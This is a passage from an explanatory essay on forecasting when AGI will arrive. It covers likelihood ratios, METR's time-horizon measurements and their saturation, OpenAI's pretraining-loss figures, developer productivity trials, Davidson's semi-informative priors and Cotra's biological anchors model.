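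Investment in AI involves a similar loop. Companies that predict AGI soon also spend the most on it, and observers then cite the spending as a sign that AGI is near. The companies may believe their predictions, but Sarma and colleagues point out that companies might also spend because letting a competitor get there first would be disastrous. A company in that position would invest heavily even if it thought AGI fairly unlikely, so its spending is weaker evidence that AGI is near, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

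A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and in the same article they call for a pause. Suppose no such system exists when 2028 begins. If nobody had paused, its absence would be evidence against their view. One might give that absence a probability of 30% if they were right about the technology and 95% if they were wrong, a ratio of about 3 to 1 against them. After a long pause, the system would almost certainly be absent whether they were right or wrong, so people could argue indefinitely about whether 2027 had been realistic.

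### Weak, absent and conflicting evidence

Enough weak evidence can settle a question. Seven independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would take Eve from 20% to 97%, but AGI forecasters have difficulty finding seven that are independent.

Evidence may be missing because nobody has looked for it. Sarma and colleagues report that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models that forecast AGI from computing power, or to find errors in their code. Unlike a failed attempt to reproduce them, this lack of testing does not count against the models, but it does mean they should not be treated as having passed a test.

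Conflicting evidence can leave a person with the same credence as no evidence at all, since results with ratios of 20 and 1/20 cancel out. But it also shows that there is something to explain, and the explanation may be more useful than either result. Sarma and colleagues describe two conflicting studies, both of AI tools that are now long out of date. In one, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. In the other, consultants using AI completed more tasks, and did them better, when the work suited the AI, but did substantially worse when it didn't. The studies conflict on whether AI makes people more productive, but they are more useful as evidence about which work it helps with and whether people can tell.

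Sometimes people call evidence weak when it is strong evidence about a different question. Suppose Gita gives AI a 30% chance of automating AI research by 2028. She puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% if that happens and 40% if it doesn't, or 46% overall. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 then raises her 30% to 90%. Her estimate for AGI by 2035 rises only to 58%, as much as direct evidence with a ratio of 1.6 would raise it. Someone who agreed with Gita about what the evidence showed, but thought automated research would lead almost directly to AGI, would have raised their estimate much more. Similarly, the recent proofs of famous mathematical conjectures show beyond doubt that AI can do outstanding mathematics, but how far they should change a person's timeline depends on how closely that person thinks mathematics is related to other work.

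### Whether forecasters share standards of evidence

Informed people might not agree on these ratios even if they worked through them together. Sarma and colleagues think the field may be in what Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners have no common standards for what counts as evidence, which questions to ask or how to interpret what they observe. If so, more data might not settle the dispute until someone finds a new way to frame it. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) quotes Kuhn describing such periods as full of "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution". Kuhn thought these debates did more to define rival schools than to produce agreement.

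Much of the evidence in the dispute about AGI is weak because people disagree about what it implies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the field has no shared rule for deciding what an advance in capability implies about generality. Even people who rely on the same graph can read it differently. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues noted strong disagreement about whether the length of coding task that AI can manage should grow faster than exponentially as developers scale up their models, and they could not say what length would amount to full automation of coding. Different answers to these two questions can lead to vastly different dates. Some forecasts cannot be tested at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the prediction "AGI 2027" in this year's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich,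 when the report does not define AGI. Without a definition, no one can assign any result a likelihood ratio for the prediction.

But forecasters seem to share some standards, because in 2026 many of them moved in the same direction in response to the same news. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In March, Cotra decided that she had been too conservative. In November, everyone in Kokotajlo's group moved to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had shortened many other people's timelines. Ten days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I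 was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

These people were not simply moving towards the dates they preferred. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, as saying that many people had moved their timelines later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Before that, a larger group had moved together in the other direction. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, and their date for automating every task also moved earlier.

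This is good evidence that forecasters share some standards, but the November shift adds less to it than the number of people involved would suggest. Many of them were reacting to the same report, and Kokotajlo's group already thought automated AI research was the likely route to AGI. Kuhn thought that people within a school share standards, so he would expect them to move together. A result that moved Kokotajlo and LeCun by similar amounts would be stronger evidence, but METR's report was unlikely to do that because it has little bearing on LeCun's crux.

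People can also move their estimates in the same direction and still disagree. Eve and Farid agreed completely about a result with a ratio of 2, and were still 56 points apart afterwards. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, but any particular date as a weak one.

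## What measures of progress can and cannot show

Nobody can measure directly how close AI is to AGI, so forecasters use indirect measures. In 2026 they have argued mostly about how long a software task AI can complete, how well new models predict text, and how much faster people work when they use AI. Critics dispute some of the figures, but the larger disagreement is about the assumptions needed to get from a figure to a date for AGI.

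### How METR measures time horizons

An AI's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on other tests were hard to relate to real abilities. In a post of the same title (2025), METR explained that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step, so task length was a natural measure.

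METR's main set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first times about four skilled professionals on a typical task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.

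METR next fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the value of t where log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, an AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

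A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project well might need far less time. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

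### The trend, and where the measurements run out

In 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper, says it rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth has sped up from roughly threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year recently, a doubling every three and a half months or so. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large enough share of companies' computing budgets that they can no longer raise that share so quickly.

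The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At seven months per doubling, that would shift any extrapolated date by about eight months. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take most people. Only METR has the data to check this.

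A steady doubling time also does not necessarily mean steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a doubling can reflect a large improvement or a small one.

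The main problem with the latest figures is saturation. A test is saturated when the best systems pass so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". Cotra explained that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide confidence interval because of this saturation. The set also contains few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long those take people. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

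Kinniment and colleagues tried to raise this ceiling in November 2026 with tasks they estimate would take people far longer, including more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

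### Extrapolating to a month of work

Forecasters use the trend to estimate when AI will complete much longer tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, which is within the range that METR considers reliable. A working month is about 167 hours, or 14 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. The horizon would reach a month in May 2028 if it doubles every seven months, or in March 2027 if it doubles every three and a half.

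If AGI requires year-long tasks, reaching it would take 7.4 doublings instead of 3.8. The table gives dates for both targets. In its last two rows, the first doubling takes seven months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in one row and 10% more in the other.

| How the horizon grows | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.5 months | March 2027 | April 2028 |
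| Doubles every 7 months | May 2028 | June 2030 |
| Starts at 7 months, each doubling 10% quicker | January 2028 | April 2029 |
| Starts at 7 months, each doubling 10% slower | September 2028 | February 2032 |

The shape of the curve matters more for distant targets. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches month-long tasks eight months sooner than if each takes 10% more, and year-long tasks almost three years sooner. On the accelerating curve, doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2031. This could make sense if a person who can manage a year-long project needs no new skill to manage a ten-year one, because an AI that had learned to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes might then handle tasks of any length. But someone who thinks longer projects keep demanding new skills has no reason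 to expect such a curve.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. METR has also seen no sign of growth slowing. But over a few doublings, mild acceleration is hard to distinguish from a plain exponential, and measurements that become unreliable at 16 hours are a poor guide to what happens at 2,000 hours.

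The assumed starting horizon and the required success rate affect the dates as much as the growth rate does. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches a month of work in January 2029 starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, and in December 2026 starting from 66 hours, the top. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 16 months if the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, because reaching a month of work then takes 2.3 more doublings.

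### From long software tasks to AGI

Even a reliable forecast of when AI will complete month-long tasks would apply only to tasks like METR's. A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks AI agents to fix problems in real software projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. In research listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half the fixes that passed. The score is therefore a valid measure of how often agents pass automated tests, but a poor measure of how often they produce code that a project would accept.

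The time horizon has a similar weakness. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, since they come with complete instructions and a program can score them. Real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unwritten goals, and METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

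These differences matter less to a forecast if AI's horizon grows at the same rate in every field. If its horizon in one field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that field is 6.6 doublings behind. The lag is almost four years if both horizons double every seven months, and under two years if they double every three and a half. AGI would then follow automated software work by a few years. If the horizon in that field grows more slowly than in software, the delay gets longer every year.

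AI capabilities may grow more slowly where results are hard to check, because reinforcement learning needs a way to grade each attempt, and a program can grade code or a mathematical answer far more easily than the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speed-up in four measures and found it in three, at about the time that companies began relying heavily on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. The exception was a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such settings. People who expect progress on checkable work to carry over to work that is hard to check can treat the time horizon as a guide to AGI, while those who doubt this have reason to treat it mainly as a forecast about programming.

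### What pretraining loss measures

Time horizons test finished AI systems. Pretraining loss tests the underlying model at an earlier stage, before reinforcement learning, by measuring how well it predicts text that it has not seen. For every token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

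loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that AI developers use loss as a common measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. The difference between GPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, and the model that does original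 mathematics would then be about ten percentage points.

A test is contaminated when its answers, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers, which may be mistaken for skill. METR's note *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* describes an example, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People publish the methods behind each record, so an AI that suggests a good method may be repeating something it has read. To avoid contamination, OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said makes a very good test because they know it is not publicly available.

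*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one, so a forecast based on loss depends on which rate the forecaster expects to last.

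The recent rate might be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the steep fall that OpenAI recorded in 2026 came from catching up, and ordinary human research is enough to explain it. If AI has instead begun to speed up the research, the fall could continue or get steeper. Both explanations predict the 2026 fall, so it is weak evidence about which is right. Continued rapid improvement after OpenAI has caught up would be harder to reconcile with gw's explanation.

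Part of the bend in the curve could also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. A second model that predicts the whole file equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens has an average loss of 1.00, so it looks worse. OpenAI changed how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have hidden some of the progress made in the slow years. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the splitting changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

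### Why a lower loss does not translate into abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. If one token in a thousand is a decisive step in an argument, and a new model raises its probability of getting such steps right from 1% to 90%, the loss falls by only about 0.0045. The model might now complete arguments it almost always got wrong before, though the drop in loss is about a fifth of the average yearly improvement of OpenAI's models before 2026. A model could achieve the same reduction by predicting every token half a percent better, including brackets and variable names, without gaining any noticeable ability.

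The later stages of training can also add abilities without changing the loss. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, although the later system was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he lists drawbacks to using it to set limits on AI development, and points out that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

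Loss can also improve suddenly while broader measures do not. Indexes that combine many tests into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have not broken from their trends as OpenAI's loss has. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use a longer output.

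To predict AGI from loss, a forecaster therefore needs to know which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI's staff, again quoted in *GPT 4.5*, expect lower loss to bring "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". They have generally been right, but they don't say which abilities will appear or when. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki at least predicts that something important will happen between 0.68 and 0.70, and the coming models will test that prediction. Someone who thinks AGI depends on understanding the physical world has less reason to care, because OpenAI measured how well its models predict computer code.

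### Developers who were slower than they thought

Measuring people's work avoids some of these problems, because the work is real. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and adapt. The developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had sped them up, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. METR randomly chose which of each developer's tasks allowed AI, so that harder tasks would not systematically end up in one group.

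The trial is better evidence about self-reports than about the limits of AI. The developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so surveys in which workers say how much time AI saves them deserve little trust. METR's time horizons compare AI with newcomers to a project, while the developers in the trial were experienced, and an AI can save a newcomer an hour on work that an expert would finish in ten minutes. The slowdown, with tools from early 2025, is therefore compatible with the long time horizons METR was measuring that year.

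METR repeated the study with newer models and reported in February 2026 that they seemed to speed developers up considerably, but it no longer trusted the method. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Leaving out those tasks lowers the measured speedup. Suppose ten tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five and does nothing for the others. It saves 25% overall, but if a developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving on the remaining six drops to 8%. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer showed how much work it had taken.

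The developers' reluctance to give up the tool suggests that they believe it is useful, but the first trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be.

METR has looked for other ways to measure the effect. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's own staff working with a coding agent to estimate the most time such agents could be saving them. Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher there can accomplish. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because people write more code when it becomes easier to write, including code they would not have thought worth writing before.

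### Slow diffusion or missing abilities

AI's measured effects on whole economies have so far been modest. People who expect AGI soon usually attribute this to slow adoption, while sceptics attribute it to abilities that AI still lacks. Economy-wide figures cannot settle the disagreement because they reflect how much work AI does, not why it doesn't do more.

If AI saves 30% of the time on each task firms use it for, and firms use it for 6% of all tasks, it saves 1.8% of working time overall. Economists would measure the same 1.8% whether AI is capable of 60% of tasks and firms use it for a tenth of those, or it is capable of only 8% and firms use it for three-quarters of those. But without any further progress in AI, wider adoption could raise the saving to 18% in the first case and to at most 2.4% in the second.

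Companies that adopt AI almost immediately, most clearly the AI developers themselves, are more informative because slow diffusion explains less of what happens there. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI and Google to extrapolations of METR's measurements. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Both companies have strong reasons to use their own models well, so the gap suggests that the models lack some necessary abilities, at least for the messier parts of research.

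The comparison is uncertain because Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' scores on other tests, in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Even if the 33-fold gap is accurate, AGI need not be far away. The gap amounts to five doublings, so if it stayed the same size, it would delay each milestone by about a year and a half at the faster growth rate and three years at the slower one. Naam's finding that the gap is growing is a more serious problem for the extrapolations. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than they predicted, and if that continues, the delay will be longer for each later milestone.

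AI can speed up research even if the length of the tasks it can complete grows slowly. According to Newsroom America, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. A company can get that much help from agents that complete only short tasks if it runs enough of them.

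## Starting assumptions and the choice of comparison

People who accept the same measurements of AI progress can still predict different dates for AGI because they started with different priors, the estimates they held before seeing those measurements. When the evidence is weak, a forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior.

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a credence, but not what the initial credence should be. Someone who has watched AI researchers miss deadlines for thirty years will probably start with a low credence that AGI is near, while someone who entered the field in 2020 and has seen little but rapid improvement will start with a high one. Both are generalising from real experience, and neither can use weak evidence to show that the other started in the wrong place.

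### Outside and inside views

Suppose a builder plans a new kitchen week by week and estimates that it will take six weeks. This is an inside view, an estimate from a model of how the thing will happen. The owner finds that the builder's last ten kitchens took eleven weeks on average, and expects eleven. This is an outside view, an estimate from a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how often or how fast something happens. The owner's estimate allows for delays that nobody foresaw when making the plan.

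But the house is a century old, and kitchens in houses that old take sixteen weeks, so the owner now has two reference classes and two answers. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, the classes give different answers, and the numbers alone don't show which class to use. With kitchens, one can check which class has predicted better. That isn't possible with AGI, which will arrive only once, if at all. AGI also belongs to several classes, as a software project, a goal that scientists have pursued for seventy years, a technology that might transform the economy, and something that experts have wrongly predicted before.

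### Seventy years without success

The simplest outside view of AGI uses only the fact that researchers have been trying to build it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and have not succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a record into a probability by asking how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only how many times it has risen so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's rule to AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

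The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). By 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance of another is 71/72, the chance of one more after that is 72/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

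71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because every number between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

Davidson thinks the rule gives too high an answer because it starts from an absurd position. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. Using two-year attempts instead of one-year attempts lowers the ten-year chance to 83%, while using one-month attempts raises it to 99%. The choice matters much less after seventy years of failure, when all three versions give about 12% for the next ten. But the high starting estimate still inflates the answer, because the rule lowers it only for past failures and doesn't account for the long time ambitious research usually takes.

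Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then in the version he prefers the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. A first-year chance of 1/N means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years, so someone who picks 1/300 gives AGI an even chance of arriving within the first 299 years.

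Davidson used reference classes to choose N. He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failed fields that this list leaves out, he got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The rarity of developments that transformed work and society suggests less than 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI the least, suggest about 1/170. He settled on 1/300, considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, and called all the arguments fairly weak.

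The table applies his formula to the ten years from 2026. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that all other evidence combined would need for someone with that prior to give AGI by 2036 a 50% chance.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI, 2026–2036 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 7 |
| 1/50 | 8% | 12 |
| 1/100 | 6% | 17 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
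| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 107 |

Someone who starts from Laplace's rule needs about three independent results as strong as the Olympiad gold medal, which had a ratio of 2, while someone who starts from Davidson's central figure needs more than five.

Seventy years of failure is also weaker evidence than sceptics tend to assume. It lowers the yearly chance of AGI from 1/2 to 1/72 for someone who started with Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 for someone who started with Davidson's central figure, because someone who expected to wait three centuries would not be surprised by a wait of seventy years. In Davidson's framework, anyone who gives AGI a very low chance in the near future must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. LeCun uses the same seventy years to make a different argument. He claims that researchers have not only failed so far but have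 repeatedly found the problem harder than they had thought.

### Counting researchers or computing power instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI gives a year with fifty AI researchers the same weight as a year with a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore tried counting research effort, treating every 1% increase in the total years of work done by AI researchers as an attempt. He assumed that effort in a normal research field grows 4.3% a year, as American research has since 1930, and estimated that AI research was growing 11% a year. At those rates, one calendar year of AI research contains about as many attempts as two and a half years in a normal field. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 then count as 40 normal years, and Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. For the ten years from 2026, the same assumptions raise the probability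 from 2.6% to 5%.

The estimate rises further if an attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train a single system. Davidson started the count at the amount of computing a dollar would have bought in 1956. By 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, the largest training run had grown by almost 18 factors of ten. He expected it to grow by another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036 if the most expensive run cost $100 million, or 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. For someone whose prior was so optimistic that the record of failure now outweighs it, the chance of success by 2036 is the share of the total growth since 1956 that comes after 2020. That share is 3.3 out of 21, or 16%, with a $100 million run and 26% with a $100 billion run.

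Davidson's central estimate on this basis was 15%. It is this high partly because he gave half the weight to starting the count only when computers became roughly as powerful as the brain, on the view that decades of failure on weaker machines are no evidence about what researchers can do with powerful ones. Averaging across all his versions and assuming a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

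A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called Davidson's framework useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson accepts that research is not a series of identical attempts, but argues that the model need not be literally true because the results depend mainly on the inputs. When he tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the chance of success was much lower in the early years but came within a factor of two of his own estimate after a few decades. A more serious limitation comes from his choice to base the estimate on what someone would believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Such a person knows nothing about what AI can do, so the result is a starting point rather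 than a forecast.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing power AGI would take and when someone could afford it. Her milestone was "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she described this as making economic growth about ten times faster. Her model became the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out its steps.

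Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ of them. The brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so she used it as her comparison. But the computation that went into "training" a human brain could be counted over one person's childhood or over the whole of evolution, so she used six versions of the comparison, called anchors, and weighted them by plausibility.

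| Anchor | What it measures | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
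| Long horizon | As for short, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted operations directly, assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm. She also counted directly for the lifetime anchor, then raised the figure, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's. For the neural network anchors, she multiplied the operations the network performs per second of experience by the number of examples it needs and the seconds of experience in each example. The length of each example is called the "horizon", and it is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a small change to the network helped. A network that uses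 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹⁴ examples takes 10³⁰ operations to train if each example lasts a second. If each lasts twelve days, training takes about a million times as many operations. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, using three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP.

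A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer as the full model. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, requires 11 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3. Together the three trends multiply the computation a developer can afford by about 2.5 a year, so closing the gap takes 28 years, until 2048. The full model gave an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median moved to 2040 on her most aggressive assumptions and 2090 on her most conservative.

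### Whether the brain is a relevant comparison

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues against every forecast of Cotra's type because brains and chips use computation too differently for a brain's computation to be a useful guide to when AGI will arrive. He likens these forecasts to expecting AGI when computers can draw 20 watts, about what a brain uses. People can see that brains and chips use energy too differently for the wattage to matter. He argues that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how either turns computation into thought. A base rate has to come from similar enough cases, and in his view evolution producing a brain is not similar enough to engineers building an AI.

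Yudkowsky breaks the date of AGI into three unknowns: how much computing power people will have, how much they will know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can't date AGI reliably without knowing both of the others. By Yudkowsky's account, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's raw power by about 2010 and that strong AI would come with it, but the computing power arrived two years early without strong AI. Yudkowsky also expects such forecasts to overestimate the computation AGI needs, because knowledge accumulates and the methods that eventually produce AGI should need less than those known at the time of the forecast.

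Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of this and still found the model useful. He writes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that AI almost certainly won't develop the way the model describes. But if brute-force training would work and somebody can afford it by 2060, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper way by then. The model therefore gives a soft upper limit on the date. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He thought a probability below 10% or above 50% for 2036 would be hard to defend.

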